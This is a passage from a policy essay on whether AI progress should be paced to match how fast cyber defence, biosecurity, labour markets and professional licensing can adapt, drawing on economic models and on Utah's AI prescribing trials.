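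If the frontier companies alone slowed down, open-weight developers would catch up in about 6 to 17 months on these figures, and the buffer would disappear. The open-weight developers might slow down somewhat anyway, because they can learn from the leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs. But the strongest open-weight models in AISI's tests are Chinese, so an American pacing rule would not bind their developers directly.

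Governments could also slow the spread of dangerous models without slowing other AI research. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives more people access to a model over time. This lengthens the buffer for the most dangerous abilities. Staged release can't work after a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Whether AI speeds up the defenders

The main objection to slowing AI for the sake of cyber defence is that defenders use AI too. If they get the best models months before attackers do, they can find and fix flaws before attackers discover them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this strategy. In 2026, Anthropic tried it by sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations, and OpenAI did the same by sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber with vetted security teams.

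Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in one release in April 2026. Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla controls the code and most copies update themselves. A hospital may depend on dozens of suppliers, and it can't restart its machines whenever an update arrives.

Repairs elsewhere have been much slower. When Anthropic announced its programme that same month, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to the company. That figure comes from the start of the programme, so it is weak evidence of how quickly companies fixed the flaws later. But other evidence also suggests that repair is the bottleneck. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws multiplying while productivity at fixing them stagnates. The backlog forced some programmes that take in such reports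 to close, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) predicted that the sharing of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber would further increase the number of reports.

Suppose the 12-month defence consists of 1 month to learn of the threat, 2 months to find the exposed systems, 7 months to fix them and 2 months to confirm the fixes.

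| Effect of AI on the defence | Months needed | With a 4-month buffer | With a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 months late | 5 months late |
| Finding is ten times faster | 10.2 | 6.2 months late | 3.2 months late |
| Finding is ten times faster and fixing twice as fast | 6.7 | 2.7 months late | 0.3 months early |

Making the search ten times faster saves less than two months. Doubling the speed of repairs saves another three and a half. AI can both find flaws and write patches, so it may eventually speed up both steps. But organisations also have to test each patch, get the change approved, and wait until they can take the system offline. Faster searches can even make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe, because a published patch helps attackers work out what the flaw was.

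Restricting a model's release also gives defenders less time when rivals are close behind, because it helps only until another company releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview on AISI's tests in the same month. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

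The objection therefore weakens the case for slowing AI but does not defeat it. Early access is most useful to large software companies with good security teams, and attackers can target someone else. Some defences work however advanced the attacker's AI is. For example, a hospital with backup power can keep treating patients during an attack on the grid. Toner recommends preparing for recovery as well as prevention, as do Bernardi and colleagues.

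### Biological defence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos Preview revealed. The fear is that AI could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus.

The evidence that AI could help non-experts recreate a virus is mixed. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for doing so as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But AI did not clearly help novices carry out the laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 people, published by the research organisation Active Site in early 2026. Only 5.2% of those with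 AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Few participants in either group succeeded, so the trial could have missed a real effect, and those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the newer models let novices make dangerous viruses.

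One defence is to stop people from buying the necessary DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to write screening standards, which suppliers to federally funded researchers would have to meet from April 2025, 18 months after the order. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to replace those standards, and they missed the deadline. If open-weight models trailed in biology by the same 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking, a rule that took 18 months would be 11 to 14 months late. AISI did not measure the gap in biology, which could be quite different.

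The screening software has to adapt as well. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the genetic code for toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They kept the details private while they and the screening companies spent about ten months developing a patch. The patched software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. There was no buffer in this case, because the design tools were already freely available.

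Vaccines have a different timeline, which starts when an outbreak does. In 2020, Britain approved the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to cut this to 100 days, but nobody has yet met that target for a new pandemic. Even in 100 days, cases would grow about 20,000-fold if they doubled every week and nothing slowed them. People would then have to wait for factories to make enough doses.

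Countries therefore also need defences that work before a vaccine exists, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect outbreaks early. Toner recommends both, along with drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can start on most of these immediately, without knowing which virus will appear. Slower AI would give them more time to finish, but it would not speed up the arrival of a vaccine after an outbreak, and could delay it if AI helps scientists design vaccines.

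The gravest-risk rule would probably choose biological defence to set the pace, because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack. But nobody can measure how long a country takes to adapt to engineered pandemics without having one, whereas security researchers can count unpatched machines every week. A government that followed the rule would have to rely on indirect measures, such as the share of DNA orders that companies screen, the number of masks in storage and how long health agencies take to detect a simulated outbreak.

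## Labour markets

A labour market has no one in charge and adapts through the separate decisions of millions of workers and employers, whereas a government can give a court more judges or a security agency more staff. Labour markets belong with the protective institutions because people can lose their jobs to a technology they never approved.

When employers use AI for work people used to do, some workers lose their jobs and look for others, and some of those workers retrain or move to another region. Young people who would have entered the shrinking occupation choose different careers, and the older workers who stayed in it eventually retire. The adjustment is complete only when hardly anyone is still worse off because of the change.

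Governments can speed up parts of this by matching job seekers with vacancies, paying for training, helping with the cost of moving and removing occupational licences that keep newcomers out of a trade. But *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) cites research in which programmes to help people back into work often had mixed results or unintended effects. No policy can do much about generational change, because someone who trains for an occupation at 22 could work in it for more than forty years.

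### How long workers take to recover

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the classic study of job loss. It used administrative records that link workers' earnings histories to information about their employers. Workers with long service who left struggling firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25% of their earnings a year. The losses began before the workers left and varied little with age or sex, but they varied more with local job prospects and the worker's former industry.

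*Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) examines people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Five years later, they earned 16% less than a comparison group. Most of the loss came from lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly if at all, rather than shorter hours. Wages probably fell because workers had skills their new employers did not need, or had lost a job that suited them unusually well. Unemployment can therefore be low even when the labour market has not adapted, because people may find work quickly and still earn less for years.

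Whole regions can take even longer to recover. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American commuting zones, or local labour markets, by how much competition they faced from Chinese imports between 2000 and 2019. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the regions had still not recovered nine years later. Over the whole period, Chinese competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the total decline. About 86% of that loss appeared as a fall in overall employment, so other industries absorbed very little of it.

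Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 left the affected regions in noticeable numbers, though economists had expected more people to move away. Government payments replaced very little of the lost income. Regions with few graduates, or with jobs concentrated in a few industries, suffered most. Employment in coal regions was also still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

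The study compares regions with each other, so it can't measure the effect on the country as a whole. Autor and colleagues accept that the United States gained modestly overall from trade with China, but they calculate that many regions became poorer in absolute terms, even after allowing for cheaper goods.

The telephone industry is a more hopeful case. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T replaced operators, most of them young women, with mechanical switches. Between 1920 and 1940, the company converted exchanges serving over half of the US network, usually switching each smaller city all at once. The researchers compared cities before and after the change in a sample of 2,846 with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately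 fell by 50% to 80%.

Yet young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and others served food. The existing operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next and found that operators in cities that switched were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women elsewhere. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. New entrants were also more likely to be harmed in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers were not hiring.

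A labour market therefore has at least two adaptation times, a shorter one for people choosing a career and a longer one for people who already have one. If the China shock counts as one capability step and adaptation is measured from its peak, the affected regions adapted at a rate below 0.11 steps a year. The rate for the coal regions is below 0.04. EU lawmakers adapted at about 0.37 steps a year after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is loose because a step in AI may not displace as many people as Chinese imports did, but labour markets are probably the slowest of the candidates.

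### Models of the best speed

Economists have tried to calculate how quickly employers should automate when workers adjust this slowly. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model an economy of separate "islands", each representing an occupation or industry. A new technology arrives on some islands and does the workers' jobs at a cost that falls over time, which pushes down their wages. Each year a fixed share of these workers moves to another island, where wages are rising. Everyone is better off in the long run, but the displaced workers lose income until they move.

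The government can tax the technology for a while, so that employers adopt it more gradually. The best tax rate at any moment is

τ = Σ (*N*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *m*) × (*v*ᵢ / *V* − 1) × *e*ᵢ,

where the sum covers all islands. *N*ᵢ is the number of workers still on island *i*, *w*ᵢ is their wage and *m* is total spending on the technology. The value to society of an extra dollar for those workers is *v*ᵢ, and *V* is the average of that value across everyone. Finally, *e*ᵢ is the percentage by which their wage falls when employers use 1% more of the technology.

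Suppose the displaced workers' total wages equal the spending on machines, an extra dollar is worth 20% more in their hands than in the average person's, and 1% more machines lower their wages by 0.3%. This adds 1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to the tax. The addition falls to 3 points when half of them have moved to other work, if nothing else changes, and the tax is zero when all have moved.

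Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to American data. They estimate that 2.7% of workers in routine jobs, such as data entry, leave those jobs each year because of automation, and that 1.8% of workers in jobs exposed to Chinese competition leave theirs. At those rates, half the workers would have left after 26 and 39 years respectively. For routine jobs, the best policy in the model would have been a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, reduced gradually afterwards. Because the tax keeps wages higher in a shrinking occupation, it gives people less reason to leave, which is a reason to phase it out sooner.

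That argument rests on fairness, because the government takes from the winners to help the losers. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too fast even if the government does not care about fairness. Displaced workers' income falls at first and partly recovers later. They would like to borrow against the later income, but banks rarely lend to people without a job, so a dollar now is worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms ignore this because they weigh present and future profits using the market interest rate. Automating a little later would move some of the workers' income to the years when they need it most.

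In one model of the US economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years if the government does nothing, and in 22 years under the best policy. Under that policy, workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Society gains 0.20% on balance, or 0.24% if people have less in savings to draw on.

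*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models people who choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and can never switch. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can observe only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it treats low earners too generously, skilled workers can cut their hours and claim the same treatment. A robot tax avoids some of this problem by raising routine workers' wages directly. In the December 2020 version, the optimal tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then falls to zero, because the last people who chose their careers before the rise in automation have retired.

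The government also has to convince young people that the tax will end. If they expect it to protect routine workers forever, fewer of them will train for other work. But a future government would be tempted to extend the tax, since by then another generation would be stuck in the occupations it had chosen.

| Model | Reason to slow adoption | Best tax on automation | What would remove the reason |
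|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo (routine jobs) | Displaced workers lose income until they find other work | 7.5% to 10% for ten years, about 1% after 35 | Payments aimed at displaced workers |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow until their income recovers | About 5%, rising to 6.5%, near zero after 25 years | Payments large enough to replace borrowing |
| Rebelo and colleagues | The tax office cannot identify routine workers | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades, then zero | Taxes that differ by occupation |

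Slower adoption is best in all three models only because something prevents the government from paying displaced workers directly. If the government could identify these workers and pay them enough, the best tax on automation would be zero. In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone lost a job to automation or for another reason. Unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes reduce the need for a tax on automation. Lehr and Restrepo find that some tax is still worthwhile, because those programmes also help people who choose to work less.

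The models are about adoption, and the case for slowing the technology itself is much weaker. A small tax on automation deters only the employers for whom a machine was barely cheaper than a worker, so society loses almost no output, and the government collects some revenue. Slower invention makes every machine more expensive than it would otherwise be and raises no revenue. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster progress always makes society better off if the best taxes are in place. Even without any tax, they estimate that slower progress would have brought no gain in the cases of routine jobs and Chinese imports. Their results therefore give a reason to slow employers' use of AI but not AI research.

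These estimates come from changes that took decades, and AI may move faster. Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing automation brings larger gains when the wage gap between automated and other jobs opens faster than it did in their data. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, slower progress could also help if most of the change came early and workers moved slowly to other jobs. An AI that took over many office jobs within three years might meet those conditions.

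The models also assume that displaced workers can move to better jobs. Amodei thinks this may not hold for AI, because it could replace human thinking in general rather than a few tasks, and he considers lasting job losses a real possibility. If the losses do last, a temporary tax would only postpone them, and the government would need a permanent way to share the income from AI.

### AI and jobs in 2026

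The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This updated their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records and put the gap at 13%. They did not find widespread displacement.

Critics doubt that AI explains the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those companies. The 2025 paper partly answered this by comparing jobs within the same firm and found that the gap remained. However, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations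 to official records and found essentially no change in their earnings or hours. Its data end in 2024, when the models could do far less.

A gap in certain jobs also doesn't show whether the young people who missed out on them found other work. Telephone operating collapsed without reducing young women's overall employment. If AI follows that pattern, the Stanford figure partly reflects people adapting by moving into other careers. But those young women had growing industries to join. The burden may also fall on different people this time, because telephone switches mostly hurt women who were already operators, whereas AI seems to be closing off entry-level jobs in some careers.

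Employers are adopting AI much more slowly than it is improving. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a US Census Bureau survey, according to figures published by August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half, though adoption may well speed up. Surveys that count any use of AI give higher numbers. An October 2026 commentary in The National cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one part of their business. But in almost every part, fewer than 10% used AI agents. The commentary also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025.

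Adoption is slow because companies have to connect AI to their own data and older software, decide who checks its work, and redesign jobs around it. Factories took years to reorganise around electric motors for similar reasons. The delay gives workers time to adjust without government action. It may not last, because an AI agent that can use a company's existing software as an employee does would require less reorganisation. Even when adoption is slow across a country, it can be sudden for individual workers, as it was for telephone operators whose city switched to automatic dialling all at once.

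Businesses have yet to use much of what AI can already do, which weakens the case for slowing frontier development to protect workers. The National welcomes a slowdown as a chance for businesses to catch up, and expects them to have years of valuable projects in customer service, software and finance even if progress stopped. Many of those projects would replace people. A pause in AI development could therefore leave displacement almost unchanged for some time, whereas a tax on adoption would immediately affect employers' decisions.

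### Compensation or delay

Under the weakest-link rule, AI development would have to wait for the labour market to adjust. Suppose that ChatGPT's release was one capability step and that the next had to wait until half of the displaced workers had moved to other work. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate for routine jobs, the next step would come in 2048. Until then, society would forgo new medicines and better cyber defences to avoid losses that are largely financial.

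A rough calculation suggests that compensating displaced workers would cost less than delaying AI. Aghion's estimate of 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would make an economy about 7% larger after a decade. Delaying that whole path by one year costs one year of the final gain, which is $2.1 trillion in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. If a worker who earned $65,000 loses 25% of that income, as in the study by Jacobson and colleagues, and the loss lasts 15 years, replacing it costs about $244,000. With $2.1 trillion, the government could do this for 8.6 million people, most of whom would still lose their jobs a year later if AI were delayed instead.

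This calculation ignores discounting and the economic cost of raising taxes, and it depends heavily on Aghion's figure. If AI added only a tenth as much to growth, the output lost to the same delay would pay for 860,000 people. The calculation also doesn't apply to a slowdown that gives workers time to retire or retrain, which could prevent some losses entirely.

Beraja and Zorzi view compensation less favourably. They calculate that a government would have to give each worker in an automated job payments over the transition equivalent to a single sum of $19,116 to help them as much as their proposed tax on automation would. The total is about $1.1 trillion. For comparison, they estimate that America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs to imports, would cost $27.6 billion on the same basis at its 2022 budget. They conclude that wage supplements could be a costly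 substitute for slower automation.

But $19,116 is less than four months of average earnings in Lehr and Restrepo's model, and the $1.1 trillion is about 16% of one year's wages across the whole workforce. A rich country could pay this over several decades. The comparison mostly reflects how little America spent on displaced workers. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income workers lost to trade, the assistance programme's payments rose by less than one cent.

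That record is the best argument for slowing adoption. The winners from a new technology can in principle compensate the losers, but they may not. The American Enterprise Institute essay *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* argues that modern safety nets and wider access to education equip rich countries to manage extremely rapid change, and that productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year would be clearly worth the disruption. The United States had both when Chinese imports arrived, and the worst-hit regions had still not recovered by 2019. The essay's optimism seems justified only for a country that improves its safety net first.

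Payments also cannot undo all of the harm. Autor and colleagues review research linking Chinese competition to more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more children in poverty. Payments might have prevented some of this by keeping families solvent, but they cannot reverse a death and may not replace the purpose and company that people get from work.

Governments can choose policies that suit the kind of loss. Wage insurance, which Amodei recommends, pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. It fits the evidence from Washington State better than unemployment benefits do, because most of the loss there came from lower wages after people had found work. Amodei also proposes tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, which would slow job losses without slowing AI research. In an interview about the study by Autor and colleagues, Hanson suggested more generous unemployment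 insurance or tax credits in regions that suffer a shock. He also suggested training displaced workers in ways tailored to the region and advising the employers that remain. When help goes to a whole region, nobody has to prove why they lost their job.

In the harm model, *c*ᵢ for labour markets therefore depends on what governments do. It is fairly small where they pay displaced workers promptly, and much larger where they don't. Even then, a tax on automation would protect workers more directly than a limit on AI capability. The case for letting labour markets influence the frontier would be strongest if AI began to replace people across most occupations within a few years, before any government could set up the payments. Slower progress would then give governments time to start the payments, which might take a year or two, but would not give workers the decades they need to adapt.

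A separate reason for gradual adoption is that it allows time to learn about a technology's dangers, which is the basis for Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Compensating displaced workers would not weaken that argument.

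## Professional licensing and product approval

Occupational licences can keep displaced workers out of a trade, and they also keep AI out. A licence gives its holders a legal monopoly on certain tasks, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court. Candidates normally complete training and pass an exam. A board, usually made up largely of members of the profession, issues the licences, investigates complaints and can suspend people who do bad work.

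A little over a fifth of employed Americans held a licence in 2024, compared with about 5% in the early 1950s. Most jobs therefore have no licensing board that could delay AI. But the licensed jobs include medicine and law, where good advice is expensive and a mistake can ruin someone's life.

Boards can also use their power to protect their members' incomes. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. So when a board objects to AI, it may be worried about patients, competition or both.

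### Why AI fits licensing badly

Most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, as the law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Some states have passed laws to ensure that only humans can hold licences.

A board learns less from examining an AI than from examining a person. The examination tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and boards rely on years of supervised training for the rest. An AI can outscore most doctors and still make a mistake that no doctor would make. Discipline also works differently, because a doctor who loses her licence loses her livelihood, while only the company behind an AI has anything to lose. A flaw in a model can harm everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients, and the company can change the model overnight.

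Product approval avoids some of these problems, because the regulator judges a device for a stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025, mostly for reading medical images. Most makers only had to show that their device was equivalent to one already on the market, a process that typically takes about five months. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Makers can now get some future updates approved in advance. The FDA has therefore adapted fairly well to software that does one job, but a general chatbot has no single purpose to test.

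An AI that prescribes drugs falls between the two systems, since states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, described such systems as devices "purporting to practice medicine", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. He said that Utah would handle its own part and let the FDA decide what to do. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

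### How slowly licensing rules change

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The first training programme opened in Colorado in 1965. Sixty years later, only a little over half of US states had given them full practice authority, which lets them work without a doctor's supervision. Utah did so in 2023.

Lack of evidence doesn't explain most of this delay. In 2000 Mary Mundinger and colleagues published a randomised trial of 1,316 patients, who fared about equally well with nurse practitioners and doctors. Later research in emergency departments was less favourable to nurse practitioners, so some caution was reasonable. But doctors' associations also lobbied against the change, and each state had to settle the argument separately.

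| Change | Start | Later point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full practice authority for nurse practitioners | First training programme, 1965 | A little over half of states, 2025 | 60 years |
| Compact letting nurses work across state lines | First states take part, 2000 | About 40 states, 2025 | 25 years |
| Compact speeding up doctors' licences in other states | Model law, 2014 | About 40 states, 2025 | 11 years |
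| Legal-services reform in Utah and Arizona | Study groups, late 2018 | Court orders, August 2020 | Under 2 years |
| AI prescription renewals in Utah | AI policy office, May 2024 | Launch, January 2026 | 20 months |

Utah and Arizona reformed their legal services rules quickly because each state's supreme court regulates its lawyers and could change the rules itself. Utah let companies not owned by lawyers offer legal services on a trial basis under supervision. Arizona removed its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms. Few other states followed, and in 2022 the American Bar Association reaffirmed its opposition to sharing legal fees with non-lawyers. A willing state can therefore change its rules in under two years, but nationwide change can take decades.

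### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah used a similar method for AI. A 2024 law lets its AI policy office and an industry's regulator suspend a state rule for one company, temporarily and on agreed conditions. Under such an agreement, the start-up Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, about 3.1 years after ChatGPT's release. If that release counts as one capability step, Utah's adaptation rate was 0.32 steps a year, close to the 0.37 for EU lawmakers. This figure overstates how fast Utah adapted, because it measures the time to a temporary trial in which doctors still approved every renewal.

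Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their health and checks their prescription records, then either recommends a renewal or refers them to a doctor. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or supply controlled substances.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day, explaining in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, so the board could not block the trial.

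The objections still had some effect. Doctronic could originally have moved to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines, and the state has removed two drugs from its list. The board also found a way to take part within months. It set up a working group that reviews proposals. Nolla Health, approved in October 2026 to prescribe acne treatments, was the first company to meet the board beforehand, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

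The trials reduce supervision in stages:

| Company | What the AI may do | Doctors check before sending | Doctors check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions | First 250 in each medicine group | All at first, then random samples |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | First 250 | Next 1,000, then at least 5% |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% |

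The August AI figures come from Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* Nolla's AI must also match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and refer every patient who needs to see a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

The first results are encouraging but limited. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore have renewed about 65 that a doctor would have held back. However, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to slides the State of Utah prepared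 for the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits.

These samples are too small to rule out rare errors. If a serious error occurs with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So even if 250 renewals in a row contain no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the figure is 3%. An error rate that high may be acceptable for acne cream, where the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a heart drug. A regulator that wants to rule out rarer errors has to wait for more cases, however capable the AI is.

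### Other states and Congress

In Illinois, by contrast, a law that took effect in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with a patient's consent, for some other support. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. About 40 states have laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have their own programs for suspending rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

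In January 2025 the Arizona Republican David Schweikert introduced a bill in Congress that would let an AI count as a prescriber if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would offer AI developers waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. Unless they pass first, both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

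Payment rules can slow the use of AI even after regulators approve it. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, proposed its first separate payment category for clinical software, covering 21 services from 2027. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that Medicare pays doctors for each service, but each additional use of an AI costs almost nothing, so a fee for every use could encourage companies to inflate their billing.

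### Amodei's contrast

In June 2026 Amodei argued that AI itself and its applications need different treatment. He wants government to be able to block dangerous AI models, but for products that AI helps people invent, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. His main example is medicine, where a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through regulatory review in the United States or Europe. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates than that process can handle.

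He recommends that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI in place of some experiments. For example, AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, or estimate how patients in a trial would have fared without the drug, so that fewer of them need a placebo. If regulators wait until these methods work to write the standards, companies will have to run unnecessary tests in the meantime.

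Slowing AI to match a slow drug regulator makes patients wait longer for new drugs. Suppose a company uses AI to discover a drug at the start of 2028 and approval takes seven and a half years. Patients can get the drug in mid-2035. If a government slowed AI enough to delay the discovery by two years, patients would wait until mid-2037. If it instead cut two years from the approval process, they could have the drug in mid-2033.

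The regulator's own deliberation takes up the smaller part of the 7 to 8 years, though. The FDA normally aims to decide within about a year of receiving a full application, and sooner for urgent drugs. Most of the rest goes to trials, which are long partly because diseases take time to develop and side effects to appear, and AI can't speed up these processes in a patient's body.

Amodei's hope that AI will produce safer and more effective drugs has mixed support so far. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of drug candidates discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, a much higher rate than usual. But only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is close to the usual rate. The samples were small and the methods are older than today's models. Still, these figures are a better argument for shortening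 some safety work than for accepting weaker proof that a drug works.

A flood of applications could also lead overworked reviewers to approve bad drugs. That would harm patients, so it is a better argument for pacing AI than slower approvals are. But a regulator can hold applications until it has enough reviewers, and charge companies fees to hire more, as the FDA already does.

### How people get around the gatekeepers

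Licensing boards and product regulators can set the pace of AI only if people cannot get what they want without their approval. The easiest way around a medical board is to ask a general chatbot. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and it doesn't need a medical licence to answer general questions. Illinois can stop a company from advertising an AI therapist, but it would struggle to stop someone from discussing depression with a chatbot that isn't marketed as therapy.

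In January 2026, five families settled lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides and severe mental health crises among teenagers, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). On 1 May, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint involving a chatbot, the first such action by a state medical board. This came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which is late for a board meant to protect the public.

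Licensing controls are harder to bypass in medicine than in law. Someone with a chatbot's advice still needs a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug and a surgeon to operate. But people may represent themselves in court, so they can file documents that a chatbot wrote, though the chatbot cannot act as their lawyer.

A human signature can also become a formality. Every prescription in the Utah trials carries a licensed clinician's name, which helps to establish who is responsible, but in the later stages no clinician sees most of them before the pharmacist does. If the AI made ten serious errors in a month and doctors checked a random 10% of its prescriptions, they would expect to see one. The state keeps other safeguards, such as automatic referrals to a doctor, and patients can still sue.

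Even a doctor who reviews every case may defer to an AI's recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion were right only 20% of the time. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate may therefore be partly due to deference. Boards could test for this by having some reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, or by inserting deliberate mistakes into the recommendations.

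People can also get around the rules by using providers abroad. A state board can't suspend the licence of a foreign company that never had one, and anyone can run an open-weight model at home. Foreign sellers already supply drugs this way. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents American regulators, has estimated that about 95% of websites selling prescription drugs operate illegally. Domestic pharmacies can also be lax. In India, where the law requires prescriptions for many drugs, a review of 66 studies estimated that 64.4% of people medicate themselves, according to Hindustan Times, though the studies varied widely.

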